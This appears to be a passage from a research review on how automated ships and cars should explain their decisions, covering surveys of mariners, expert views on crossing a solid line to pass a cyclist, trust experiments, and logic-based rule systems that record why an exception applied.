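*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey of maritime professionals and students, conducted through the Antwerp Maritime Academy and its alumni network. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it, and about half of those 66 were captains or officers of the watch.

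Respondents imagined being a ship's master whose officer had called them to the bridge too late. They looked at chart and AIS images of an encounter and wrote down what they would do. Then they saw the images again with the decision of a "maritime assistant" and scores for how much speed and rudder had influenced it. The first encounter was clear, while the second was ambiguous, with four more vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy close by. The researchers had prepared the assistant's output in advance, and it was correct every time.

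Respondents' trust in the assistant was almost the same after both encounters (p = 0.936). They tended to disagree that it was deceptive or unreliable, but were neutral about positive statements, such as that they could trust it. Neither age nor time at sea made a statistically significant difference. The stable ratings are hard to interpret because the assistant gave respondents no reason to lose trust in it. Respondents also rated it only after seeing its explanations, so the survey cannot show whether the explanations affected their trust.

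Few respondents said that the assistant had changed what they intended to do. Their own answers and the assistant's both generally matched the expected ones, so they had little reason to change their plans. The result therefore does not show that they would ignore the assistant when they were wrong.

The ratings of the explanations are weaker evidence. Researchers often check a questionnaire with Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when answers to the items rise and fall together. If the items vary by similar amounts, alpha is *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *k* is the number of items and *r* is their average correlation. The 11 trust items had alphas of 0.91 and 0.94 in the two encounters, which implies an average correlation of about 0.5. The eight explanation items had alphas of only 0.63 and 0.61, which implies an average correlation of about 0.17. Jirak and colleagues found that these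 eight items measured three separate things.

The researchers also reversed the scores on two items because answers to them correlated negatively with answers to the other items. One of the two was about whether the assistant's output was predictable, so finding it predictable lowered the score for the explanations. The individual items are therefore more useful than the total. Respondents found the output easy to understand, for example, but a high importance score for the rudder shows a master only that the turn mattered, not which ship or rule made it necessary.

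In written comments, respondents thought the assistant could give young officers confidence and save time. They also worried that an officer "would stop thinking by himself" and that junior officers would never learn to judge traffic. Others pointed out that faulty sensors, jamming or false GPS signals could make the assistant give wrong advice. Some doubted that it could handle a series of linked encounters, and some feared more alarms and distraction on the bridge. To address these worries, an explanation would have to report the state of the inputs and indicate when the system could not handle a situation, without adding much to the screen.

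### Overtaking a cyclist across double yellow lines

For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles, 12 from academia and 6 from industry, most of whom worked in the Netherlands, the United States or Britain. They asked what factors should affect how a car plans a manoeuvre, and sorted the answers into 13 categories of reasons.

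Six of the categories concern law and public expectations: regulatory compliance, social legitimacy, fairness, adaptation to local norms, environmental responsibility, and acceptance by users and the public. Efficiency and comfort concern the trip itself. Two more, minimising risk and managing interactions, concern other people on the road. The remaining three concern control: continuous monitoring by the vehicle, clear requests for the driver to take over, and the readiness of the driver and the system.

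The experts then watched a video of a car taking a passenger to an important meeting. The car comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed on a road with double solid yellow lines. The opposite lane is empty, but there is no safe passing zone in sight. The researchers asked what would happen next and why.

Those who expected the car to stay behind the cyclist mostly cited the law and safety. Five thought the human driver would take over and pass. Some experts also said what the car *should* do. Only one wanted it to wait, and this was the only expert with a background in the law on automated vehicles. Several others wanted it to pass even if that broke the rule.

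They accepted the violation when passing was safe and waiting caused problems. A car that follows closely can make a cyclist nervous, and a growing queue can lead to riskier behaviour. One expert would also let a car depart from the speed limit to match surrounding traffic if keeping to the limit increased the risk, but did not want cars to copy drivers who routinely ignore the rules at roundabouts.

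Suryana and colleagues derive three principles from these answers. Safety always comes first. If strict compliance with traffic rules conflicts with values such as comfort, efficiency or the environment, the car should act pragmatically, as long as safety is fully maintained. Compliance remains the default, and departures need tight limits and a justification.

The second principle goes further than traffic law, which does not treat a passenger's delay as necessity. Britain's 10 mph exception for passing cyclists would apply only if the car in the video was travelling at 20 mph or less. Several of the experts would accept "I passed to keep traffic moving" as a reason, but a court would not. Regulators who agree with the experts should write a wider exception into the law rather than let each developer decide when efficiency justifies crossing a solid line.

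Although the experts gave priority to safety, some cited it as a reason to stay behind the cyclist and others as a reason to pass. An explanation that mentions only "safety" therefore gives a supervisor almost no information. It needs to include who was at risk, from what, and why the other option was worse. Whether passing is safe also depends on how much clear road the car can see, which the description of the video does not specify.

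The researchers produced the ranking by interpreting open-ended answers. They also asked the experts to rank the interests of the passenger, the cyclist and the road policymaker, but left those results for later work. They asked which reasons should guide the car, not which reasons people want to hear in an explanation. The two sets of reasons should overlap, since an explanation will look incomplete if it omits a reason the car ought to have considered.

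### What people ask for and what helps them

The system in the 2023 simulator study was a mock-up, and an experienced navigator had chosen its routes beforehand. The students still rated their understanding of how it arrived at its suggestions at 59 out of 100, because they had supplied plausible reasons themselves. People's ratings of an explanation therefore cannot show whether it matches how the system made its decision, and an engineer has to check that against the software.

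The ratings also don't show whether people would catch a mistake. The same students gave the system 58 out of 100 for trustworthiness, although half its routes were not the best available, and two students said that none of its suggestions had been misleading. In their 2025 study, Madsen and colleagues found that the layers did not improve every level of situation awareness and noticed a tendency towards passive decision-making.

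People also tend to ask for things they already know. Every student wanted a function for trying out a manoeuvre, which may be because ship radars commonly have one. None of the requests that Madsen and colleagues report concerns how sure the system was that another ship would not act, although a stand-on ship's decision to turn depends on that. Developers should treat such requests as a good starting list, then run experiments to find out which items help and what is missing.

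### Information needs by audience

The table lists direct requests and needs that follow from what people said about their work or worries, which are marked "Implied". Mariners and driving experts agree where both columns have an entry.

| Audience | What they need to be told | Mariners | Driving experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising officer or remote operator | What will happen with the proposed manoeuvre, and without it | Requested | – |
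| Supervising officer or remote operator | Which ships the system considered, which rule it applied and what else it could do | Requested | – |
| Anyone supervising the system | How it builds its picture, and whether its sensors are working | Requested | – |
| Anyone who may have to take over | That the system is reaching its limits, while there is still time to act | Implied | Requested |
| Passenger who can take control | Why the car is waiting or pulling out | – | Implied |
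| Nearby ships and road users | What the vessel or vehicle is about to do | Implied | Requested |
| Regulator or court | Why the speed was safe in those conditions, including any departure from a limit | Implied | Implied |
| Accident investigator | Which rules the vehicle broke, and when | – | Requested |

The mariners and driving experts agree most clearly on what people outside the ship or car need. Several driving experts wanted cars to signal their intentions, and one noted that a car can signal a pedestrian to cross by slowing down. The Norwegian navigators try to avoid movements that others could misread. For example, a ship pointing into the wind to stay on track can look as if it is heading straight for another vessel. A clear manoeuvre may help people outside more than any explanation.

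Both groups also doubt that a person can watch passively and still step in at the right moment. Mariners feared that officers would lose vigilance and skill. One driving expert said that attention naturally declines when people only supervise, and another asked for clear and timely warnings before a driver has to take over.

The last two rows have the weakest support. The request for a log came from one driving expert, who wanted cars to record when they run a red light. None of these studies reports interviewing regulators, accident investigators or judges. Suryana and colleagues list regulators and insurers among the groups to include in future work. The seven students only played the part of remote operators. Zhang and colleagues find that operators' unsafe actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies. Researchers who interview working operators should therefore start by asking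 what they need to know when they take over a ship mid-encounter.

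## Experiments on whether explanations help operators and passengers

Mariners asked for a trial function, a view of the sensors and a way to see which rules were applied. To test whether these features help, researchers have to vary what people see and compare what they then understand and do. They have run many such experiments with cars but only a few with ships.

### How researchers measure trust and understanding

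Researchers usually let people experience automated driving with and without explanations, then give them a questionnaire. Ranjan, Kulkarni and Musharraf, in *Potential of explanations in enhancing trust* (2025), found this pattern in most of the 25 car studies they reviewed. The questionnaires define trust differently. *Vision-Integrated LLMs for Autonomous Driving Assistance* (2025) applied the Trust in Automation scale before and after people saw a driving assistant's output. The scale has six components, including reliability, understanding, the developers' intentions and familiarity. Familiarity will probably rise during any session, with or without explanations.

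In *Law and Order*, Stampf, Knuth and colleagues (2024) used a six-item scale that measures trust in one situation. Such a scale suits departures from the rules better than a general measure of trust, because a passenger may trust a car on a motorway but not when it pulls out across a solid line.

Other measures depend less on opinion. In four of the studies that Ranjan and colleagues reviewed, participants had a second task on another screen, such as finding a target among similar shapes. How much they attend to it shows how much attention they think the road needs. Researchers can also ask people to choose between relying on the car and taking control. The best questions for measuring understanding are ones with a right answer, such as which ship the system is avoiding, because people may misjudge their own understanding.

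Higher trust is a success only if it is calibrated. Suppose a system makes 90 good proposals and 10 bad ones. An operator accepts 72 of the good ones and 5 of the bad ones without explanations, and 81 and 8 with them. Total acceptance rises from 77 to 89, and a trust questionnaire would probably show a rise too. The operator overrides nine fewer good proposals but accepts three more bad ones. If accepting a bad manoeuvre does more than three times as much harm as overriding a good one, the explanations have made the ship less safe.

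An experiment can detect this only if the system is sometimes wrong, and the assistant in Jirak and colleagues' survey never was. The bridge-simulator test by Madsen and colleagues included some poorer routes, so it could have measured calibration directly by counting how often the students left each kind of route. The published results are instead ratings, which varied greatly between questions. The students gave the system 44 out of 100 for how comfortable they would be relying on it for critical decisions, well below their rating of its trustworthiness. One student gave it 64 for trustworthiness and 16 for comfort.

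The autopilot in that test followed the suggested route unless the student intervened, so a student who was still working out the situation accepted the suggestion by default. All seven students saw the same route line with no reasons given, so the test revealed what confused them but not whether reasons would have helped.

### What 34 navigators understood

The most direct evidence for ships comes from van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (2024). They asked 34 navigators to interpret the information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings, in 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity. The researchers also varied the system's transparency across four levels, which differed in how much the navigators saw of its decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs.

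These levels build on three display layers that van de Merwe and colleagues had designed. The layers come from a simple model in which people acquire information, analyse it, make a decision and carry it out. The display starts with the decision and works backwards, because the team reasoned that a supervisor first needs to know whether the system can avoid the collision. The content came from a study of navigators' tasks in *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe's 2024 thesis, which drew on the COLREGs and on observations and interviews with 11 navigators. The study identified what information a supervisor might need, but not how much to show at once without overloading them.

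In the experiment, more transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their mental workload. However, when the display also showed the system's reasoning, they took longer to understand its decisions and plans.

Complex traffic lowered situation awareness, increased workload and slowed the navigators down, whatever the display showed. The exception was the second level of situation awareness, understanding what the information means, where transparency cancelled out the effect of complexity. Navigators understood the system's reasoning well even in difficult traffic. In the team's earlier design work, "complex" meant that obstacles ruled out some avoiding manoeuvres. A ship is also most likely to need to depart from the rules in these situations, so the reasoning layer seems to help most when supervisors have the greatest need for it.

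The extra time matters less on a stand-on ship with eight minutes available than in an emergency. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise care in time-critical applications. A sensible display would show the decision immediately and the reasoning after one key press. The layers would work this way if the operator could switch them on and off.

The navigators' task was to interpret the system. The University of South-Eastern Norway's *Public defense* (2024), a summary of the thesis, states that transparency makes it easier for operators to decide whether to intervene. That is plausible, but an operator can fully understand a bad plan and still accept it. The traffic situations that the team developed in 2023 were also simple, with only one other ship in conflict with the autonomous ship at a time and no bad weather or technical failure. A supervisor's hardest job may be to notice when the system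 shows high confidence in a picture based on a faulty sensor.

The broader evidence on supervisors is also mostly favourable. Ranjan and colleagues cite an earlier review by van de Merwe's team of 17 articles on safety-critical work, which found that transparency helped situation awareness and performance without adding to workload. But *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports an exception from simulated nuclear plants. Transparency helped operators in two experiments with automation that controlled single components, but the benefit did not reappear in a third, where the automation took over whole procedures. A system that navigates a ship by itself is closer to the third case, so the result from the 34 navigators needs repeating with other displays and crews.

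### One ship or three, 20 seconds or 60

In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) had 32 participants, some of them navigators and some video gamers, monitor either one or three simulated vessels for 5 or 30 minutes. The participants then had 20 or 60 seconds to deal with a critical event. Only some participants had a decision support system.

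Each participant intervened twice, first when the automation detected a problem and handed over control, and then when the participant had to notice the problem and take over. Participants performed worse with three vessels, with less time and without decision support. Longer monitoring affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance. Neither navigators nor gamers did better overall.

The experiment had 32 participants and varied five factors, each with two settings, giving 32 possible combinations. If Veitch and colleagues divided the participants evenly, each comparison is between two groups of 16. Groups of that size are big enough to detect a large effect of, for example, having three vessels, but too small to establish whether decision support makes up for the extra vessels, which a company planning a remote operations centre would most like to know. Because the handover always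 came first, any difference between the two events could be due to practice.

The experiment compared having decision support with having none, so it does not show whether adding reasons to a suggestion would help. Reading reasons takes time, as the 34 navigators showed, and a ship at 15 knots covers about 150 metres in 20 seconds. With so little time, an operator probably benefits more from a clear proposal and a working override than from a description of the rejected alternatives. A remote operations centre that wants its operators to judge reasons should therefore raise the alarm early and limit how many ships each person watches.

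### Early experiments with cars

In 2015, Koo and colleagues compared messages that told drivers what the car was doing, why it was doing it, or both. According to *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024), drivers in that study drove most safely when given both but preferred to hear only the reason. Preference is therefore a poor basis for choosing an explanation for a driver who may have to act.

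Later studies often still relied on stated preferences. *To Explain or Not to Explain* (2020) asked people where they would sit in an ordinary car, an autonomous car and an autonomous car that gives explanations, using their choice of seat as a rough sign of trust. Of those who would change seats between the ordinary car and the autonomous car without explanations, 87.5% would do so because they did not fully trust it and wanted to be able to take control. Of those who would change again once the car gave explanations, 83.3% said they would feel relaxed. These percentages could come from as few as eight and six people respectively, and nobody had to sit in a moving car.

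All 20 participants in *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) preferred to hear an explanation before a manoeuvre rather than after it. That timing would also suit a supervising driver at the solid line. The study also tested whether wrong explanations reduced comfort for more than 60% of people and found too little evidence that they did. But with only 20 participants, at least 17 would have had to report reduced comfort to pass an exact test at the usual 5% level. The result is therefore no reason to think wrong explanations are harmless, and a much larger experiment has since shown that they are harmful.

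### Wrong reasons for correct driving

In a study presented at a conference in 2025, Kaufman and colleagues showed 232 people in the United States videos of simulated driving, each 10 to 30 seconds long. Each scene had three versions that differed only in the explanation. In one scene, the car brakes for a pedestrian, and the three explanations were (1) that it was braking for a pedestrian, which is correct, (2) that it was braking for a cyclist, which is the right action but the wrong reason, and (3) that it was merging to the right for a cyclist, which is wrong on both counts.

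Each participant rated all three versions of nine scenes. The table gives average ratings on scales from 0 to 10, except for one measure, which is the share of answers in which people would rather rely on the car than take control.

| Explanation | Comfort relying on the car | Would rely on the car | Satisfaction with the explanation | Confidence in its driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4.59 | 36.5% | 6.38 | 5.16 |
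| Wrong reason | 3.48 | 24.3% | 3.13 | 3.68 |
| Wrong action and reason | 2.71 | 16.0% | 2.20 | 2.84 |

All the differences between the versions were statistically significant. Giving a wrong reason did more damage than then misdescribing the action as well. Even with correct explanations, people preferred to take control almost two-thirds of the time.

Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that errors in the car's explanations lowered people's opinion of its driving, which had not changed, but this reaction could be reasonable. If the explanations reflect how the car makes decisions, a car that reports a cyclist where there is a pedestrian has misperceived the scene, and next time the mistake could affect how it drives. If a separate program writes the explanations, the mistake may have nothing to do with the driving. Passengers cannot tell which kind of system they have. A manufacturer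 could therefore make people distrust a good driving system by adding an explanation generator that is only loosely connected to it.

When the error was to describe an action that would have caused an accident, satisfaction and confidence in the driving each fell by almost another half point. People were less willing to rely on the car in scenes they considered dangerous, but for a given level of danger, they were more willing to rely on it when the driving looked difficult. A swerve across a solid line to avoid a child is likely to seem both dangerous and difficult, so these results do not predict how a passenger would react to it.

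The participants could see the pedestrian, and they saw correct and incorrect versions of the same scene. An error about the car's reasons is much harder to spot. If the car crossed the line because its penalty for delay had grown large, but the explanation given is that waiting was unsafe, passengers can see nothing on the road that contradicts it. Kaufman and colleagues cite research by Cabitza and colleagues on other AI systems, in which people without expertise tended to miss wrong explanations and believe the system. The experiment is good evidence that people judge a car more harshly for errors they notice, but it doesn't show that they would notice an unfaithful explanation.

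### Timing and level of detail

Research from 2025 and 2026 examines more closely how much a car should tell people, and when. *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) recruited 206 licensed drivers online and varied whether the car's interface gave them a lot of information or a little. Each person saw only one level, which avoids a weakness in Kaufman and colleagues' design, where people could compare versions of the same scene. Participants then chose among several options, from driving manually to letting the car drive under certain conditions, and rated their confidence, comfort and trust. This graded choice reveals more than a yes-or-no question about taking over, since many drivers would want to keep some assistance.

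*When2Talk* (2026) examines when a car should speak to its passengers. Participants experienced different policies for when the car spoke, in blocks of three episodes. After each event, they rated whether the car's speaking or staying silent had been appropriate, whether it had interrupted them needlessly, and whether it had helped them understand the event. The study's trust score averages their confidence in the car's *communication* with ratings of its reliability and trustworthiness. A car could therefore raise its trust score by staying quiet while a passenger reads, even if the passenger shouldn't trust its driving.

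The study also asked how a passenger's activity should affect when the car speaks. It may well be best for the car to stay silent during routine overtaking if the passenger has no controls, but a supervising driver needs the message before the car pulls out, even if it interrupts a conversation. Researchers should therefore not use passengers' reports of annoyance to decide when supervising drivers get messages.

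Some recent studies still measure only opinion. In *What's Happening* (2025), 27 of 30 people believed that explanations would significantly improve their trust, and 21 felt uneasy when they could not understand a car's behaviour. One participant gave a useful example of an explanation: "the car turned left to avoid colliding with a parked car". That would reassure many passengers when the car crosses the solid line, but a supervisor or court would also ask whether the opposite lane was clear and why the car didn't wait.

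### When the vehicle breaks a rule for a good reason

Researchers tend to leave rule-breaking out of experiments on explanations. Kaufman and colleagues removed three of their 27 scenes from the analysis because the car had exceeded the speed limit, crossed the centre line in a turn or failed to yield properly. This was reasonable because they wanted faultless driving in every version. They kept a scene in which the car crosses the middle of the road to overtake a slow vehicle, but treated the driving in all the remaining scenes as lawful.

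Stampf and colleagues studied the opposite conflict, in which the car obeys the law but its user wants it to break the law. They showed 49 people in Germany videos of three such situations. In one, the car drives past a friend who is waiting in a no-stopping zone and parks 100 metres further on. Most participants wanted the car to obey the law, yet most also said that they would intervene to get their way. In a virtual-reality study with 30 people, the researchers then compared three ways for a car to respond when its user wants to break a parking rule. The three differed in whether they passed responsibility, or both responsibility and control, to the user. People felt more conflict with all three than when driving manually, and trust did not differ among the three, so a better way of handling the conflict may not remove it.

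*Should AI be allowed to break the law?* (Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on how people judge autonomous cars and human drivers that use their discretion to avoid a danger or keep traffic moving, such as by straddling a solid line to let an ambulance through. Participants blamed the cars more than human drivers for the same illegal action, and trusted them less. For legal actions, the difference depended on how urgent the situation was. Seeing a car use its discretion could raise or lower people's acceptance of autonomous cars in general, depending on the outcome. Manufacturers therefore cannot expect the public to judge a justified line crossing by its reasons alone. However, the experiments compared drivers, actions and outcomes, so they do not show whether a good explanation would reduce the blame.

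No published experiment appears to have given participants different explanations of a vehicle breaking a rule for a good reason. The closest evidence comes from *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019), in which a robot in a shop answers questions such as why it did not leave while holding everything. Three groups, with 89 participants in total, each rated a different type of explanation. The group that saw the full justifications found them easier to understand than the other two groups found theirs. The type of explanation also affected trust in the robot's ability to obey norms in a principled way, but the difference between the full justifications and one of the two alternatives fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.060).

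*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three much larger experiments, with 3,596 participants in total. The robots had to violate one norm to uphold another. Justifications, which named the norm or value that the robot had upheld, reduced disapproval and restored perceived trustworthiness better than explanations that only gave the reason for the action. Justifications worked even on participants who thought the robot had made the wrong choice. These participants still blamed the robot for the act, but they credited it with being able to make trustworthy decisions.

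This suggests that a car that crosses a solid line should tell its passengers what it was protecting as well as what was in the way. It is also a reason for caution, because a justification that restores trust even in people who disagree with the decision may also restore it when the decision was dangerous. A company could then repair its reputation after every departure from the rules without making those departures safer.

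The missing experiment would need two kinds of crossing, one justified and one not, for instance because an oncoming car is too close. One group of participants would get no explanation, one would get the cause of the crossing, and one would get a justification for it. An explanation would count as helpful if people who got it approved justified crossings more often, and rejected unjustified ones more often, than people who got none. If a justification raised the share of people who reject the unjustified crossing from 50% to 65%, researchers would need about 170 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Recruiting that many people is easy online but very hard if they must be licensed navigators.

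### What simulators and videos leave out

Of the 25 car studies that Ranjan and colleagues reviewed, 14 used driving simulators and eight used videos filmed or simulated from the driver's point of view. Others used virtual reality or still images. In one of the few studies conducted in real traffic, a professional driving instructor explained decisions aloud while driving.

Simulators let researchers repeat a dangerous encounter exactly, which they could not ethically do on a road or at sea. But participants know they can't be hurt, and they usually expect something to happen. A participant who watches a 20-second video has no time to get bored, and one who clicks "take control" does not have to steer. Even the 30 minutes of monitoring in Veitch and colleagues' experiment is short compared with a working watch, so the experiment may understate the effects of boredom. A single session also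 can't show whether people stop reading explanations after seeing a hundred of them without incident.

The explanations are also often artificial. Kaufman and colleagues wrote theirs in advance, and an experienced navigator chose the routes for Madsen's students. This is the right way to isolate the effect of wording or content, but it means the results come from explanations of known accuracy, which a real system may not be able to provide.

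Del Re, Sauer and colleagues (2024), in *Want a Ride?*, tested whether attitudes predict behaviour by having twelve people ride in a real autonomous car while doing something other than driving. The passengers' attitudes towards autonomous driving had no detectable effect on how often they intervened or where they looked. Del Re and colleagues conclude that studies without field tests may be unreliable. Twelve people are too few to support such a broad conclusion, since a simple correlation in a group that small would have to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant. Still, the result is a good reason not to predict behaviour on the road from a rise in questionnaire trust.

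### How far the results from cars apply to ships

Ranjan and colleagues reviewed car studies published between 2015 and January 2023 to learn about ships. They argue that knowledge from cars should transfer because autonomous vessels are a kind of autonomous vehicle. They also argue that ship researchers have proposed explanation methods without checking whether those methods build trust in practice.

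The review found that explanations produced a statistically significant improvement in understanding in every study that measured it. They also generally increased trust and usually reduced anxiety, but these effects were not always significant. Some of the mixed results may be due to small samples. The median study had 40 participants. If it split them into two groups of 20, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, which is a large effect to expect from a few sentences on a screen. The review compares the studies' conclusions and does not pool their data, so it provides no estimate of the average effect size.

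The finding on understanding probably also applies to ships, because the 34 navigators showed the same result with a different display and task. The finding on trust is less useful at sea, because 12 of the 25 studies concerned fully autonomous cars, whose occupants have nothing to supervise. Feeling calmer benefits those occupants, but it is dangerous for a remote operator to feel calmer when a ship is turning the wrong way.

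The results on timing from car studies need even more care when applied to ships. A car may have to explain a decision within seconds to someone with no training. A navigator may have minutes and can check the explanation against the radar, so longer explanations should be practical on ships in open water. This extra time does not help an operator who switches to a ship in trouble after watching five others, a job with no close equivalent in car studies.

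The experimental methods of the car studies transfer best to ships. Ship researchers could keep the manoeuvre constant and change only the explanation, as Kaufman and colleagues did. They could also make some of the manoeuvres wrong, which the car studies seldom do. In a version of the 34-navigator experiment, for example, the stand-on ship could turn too early in a quarter of the encounters, with a fluent reason each time. Comparing how many of those turns navigators stopped with and without the reasoning layer would show whether transparency improves supervision as well as understanding.

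## Logical rule systems that record why a rule was set aside

In most of the experiments with cars, researchers wrote the explanations by hand, but a ship or car in service has to produce its own. The most direct way is to write the law in a form that a computer can apply. The computer then checks each rule against the sensor data and stores the result. If a rule has an exception, the record can show which of the exception's conditions held at the time.

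### Writing a rule with an exception

Engineers usually write such rules in temporal logic, which adds a few operators for time to "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). G means that something holds at every moment, F that it holds at some later moment, and U that one thing holds until another does. The operators connect predicates, statements such as "the light is red" that are true or false at a given moment. *Pointwise-in-Time Explanation for Linear Temporal Logic Rules* (2023) includes this sample rule for turning right:

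G(want-right-turn ∧ ¬no-right-on-red → stop U ((red ∧ clear-ahead) ∨ green))

If the car is going to turn right and no sign forbids turning on red, it must stay stopped until the light is green, or until the light is red and the way ahead is clear. Metric temporal logic adds time limits. For example, F[0,8] means "within eight seconds". Signal temporal logic also measures by how much a rule is satisfied or broken.

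*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) writes exceptions into the condition that determines when a rule applies. It also separates codification, which turns the legal text into logic, from concretisation, which defines what each predicate means in practice and involves much of the legal judgement.

Manas and Paschke work through a German example in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*. A car at a red light at a junction must either be stopped at the stop line or be crossing the line with an emergency vehicle behind it. "Stopped" means slower than 0.1 m/s, and the line counts as in front of the car only if it is within one metre. Read literally, this means a car that waited a metre and a half short of the line would break the rule.

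They tested this exception and one other, in which a car must stop for a pedestrian even though its light is green. For each, they used one driving scenario that followed the exception and one they had altered so that it didn't. Every second, the monitor recorded whether each predicate was true.

In the altered red-light scenario, the car stays behind the line and the emergency vehicle hits it. Manas and Paschke count this as a failure to meet the specification, but stopping at the line satisfies the formula as printed, which permits the car to cross but doesn't require it to. The formula also doesn't require the junction to be clear, so a car that pulled out in front of a lorry would also satisfy it. Anyone who can read the formula can find these gaps, which is an advantage over a neural network.

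Checking a rule took 2.7 seconds on average. A car at 50 km/h travels about 37 metres in that time, so this version is too slow to check a swerve before the car makes it. It would be fast enough for a car waiting behind a stalled vehicle, or for an investigator reviewing a decision afterwards.

### The solid line, from sensor data to log entry

Manas and colleagues use the stalled vehicle to illustrate the same approach, with a base rule against crossing a solid line and an exception for passing the vehicle with caution. They don't give a formula. One for the British exception could look like this:

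G(solid-line ∧ cross → stationary ∧ blocked ∧ clear)

G(cross → F[0,8] back-in-lane)

The car may cross a solid line only if the vehicle ahead is stationary, the rest of the lane is too narrow to pass in and the opposite lane is clear. It must also return to its lane within eight seconds. A full version of the rule would add Britain's other exceptions with "or".

Suppose the car is standing behind a van and needs 27 metres to pull out, pass it and return. At an acceleration of 1.5 m/s², this takes six seconds, in which an oncoming car at 50 km/h covers 83 metres. The designers add the 53 metres that the oncoming driver would need to stop, using the European Commission's figures for turning across traffic. The opposite lane must therefore be clear for 163 metres. The software turns the sensor data into predicates:

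| Sensor data | Threshold | Predicate |
|---|---|---|
| Line is solid, with 97% confidence | At least 90% | solid-line: true |
| Van at 0.0 m/s for 45 seconds | Below 0.1 m/s for 30 seconds | stationary: true |
| 1.3 m free beside the van | Less than 2.4 m | blocked: true |
| Opposite lane visible and empty for 180 m | At least 163 m | clear: true |

All the conditions hold, so the car crosses the line and stores this entry:

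| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Manoeuvre | Crossed solid line at 14:32:07.0, back in lane at 14:32:13.1 |
| Base rule not followed | Do not cross a solid line |
| Exception applied | Passing a stationary vehicle, where necessary and safe |
| Evidence that it was necessary | Van stationary for 45 seconds; 1.3 m free, 2.4 m needed |
| Evidence that it was safe | Opposite lane empty for 180 m; 163 m needed |
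| Assumption | No oncoming vehicle faster than 50 km/h |
| Alternative rejected | Waiting: no sign that the van was about to move |
| Legal status | Permitted by the exception, no breach |
| Supporting data | Images and tracks from 60 seconds before the crossing; versions of the software and the rules |

This entry covers most of what a court would ask about the crossing, including why the car didn't wait. It also shows the weak points in the decision. If an oncoming driver did 60 km/h, the car would need 198 metres, more than it could see. The test for a stationary vehicle is also too crude, because a van at the back of a queue at a long red light would satisfy it. The designers would need another predicate, such as one that checks that no vehicles are queuing in front of the van.

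### Permission and the actual reason

A log entry like this is a faithful explanation only if the rules helped determine what the car did. In *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022) describe a program that advises the car on which actions the rules allow, but the car's own system, which may be proprietary and opaque, makes the decision. The same adviser could therefore work with any car.

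However, the adviser's record shows only what the law allowed, not why the car moved, so it can soundly justify the move without faithfully explaining it. A manufacturer could partly fix this by preventing the car from crossing without the adviser's permission. The exception would then be one cause of the crossing, though not the only one.

### Excusable violations of the Highway Code

In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) write the UK Highway Code's rules on junctions (rules 170 to 183) in Logical English, and use the same set for human drivers and automated vehicles. Logical English is a restricted form of English that a program translates into Prolog, a programming language that derives conclusions from stated facts and rules. A lawyer could therefore read the rules without learning to program.

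Their simulation has three roads and two junctions, one with traffic lights and one with stop signs. A monitor, which works like a roadside camera, records a potential violation if a vehicle has a red light and isn't stopped. A validator then checks whether the rules allowed that vehicle to enter the junction. If they did, the violation is "mitigated". Otherwise it is "punishable" and can lead to a penalty. Crossing on red is therefore a mitigated violation for an ambulance but a punishable one for an ordinary car.

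This division would suit California's new police notices. A notice could serve as the monitor's report, and the manufacturer would then have to supply the facts the validator needs.

However, the worked example includes only one mitigating circumstance, that the vehicle is an ambulance, which depends on the type of vehicle rather than on a hazard. Sartor and colleagues also mention a driver who avoids a penalty for speeding because of a medical emergency. Their program would classify that violation as punishable, because it checks only whether the rules permitted the action. English law distinguishes a permitted action from a breach that a court excuses, so a log for British roads needs a category for each. Sartor and colleagues leave for future work how an automated vehicle should behave when a human driver might decide to break a rule.

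### Ranking the rules and breaking the least important

In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) describe listing every exception in advance as cumbersome and often intractable. They instead rank the rules and let the planner choose the path that violates them least. This system chooses the manoeuvre itself, unlike an adviser or a monitor, so the ranking both causes the decision and justifies it.

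Their main example is a car that comes up behind a broken-down vehicle. Avoiding a collision ranks first, making progress second and staying in the lane third. The planner grades how badly each path violates each rule, and compares paths on the first rule before looking at the second. This is a lexicographic order, the way a dictionary sorts words by their first letter, then their second. The example has five possible paths:

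| Path | Collision (0–1) | Lack of progress (0–6) | Leaving the lane (0–3) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b: passes and returns to its lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| a: passes but does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| c: gets furthest but does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| e: stays in its lane and makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| d: collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The score is 32 × collision + 4 × lack of progress + leaving the lane. The two lower rules can add at most 4 × 6 + 3 = 27, which is less than 32, so no gain in progress can outweigh a collision. In the ship planner that Jose and colleagues ran, by contrast, enough small gains could outweigh a breach of the COLREGs.

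The table also provides a contrastive explanation. The car left its lane because staying there would have scored 5 for lack of progress instead of 1, and progress ranks above staying in the lane. If that ranking were reversed, the planner would choose path e and the car would wait behind the obstacle. A good explanation must therefore also justify the ranking, which the planner cannot do.

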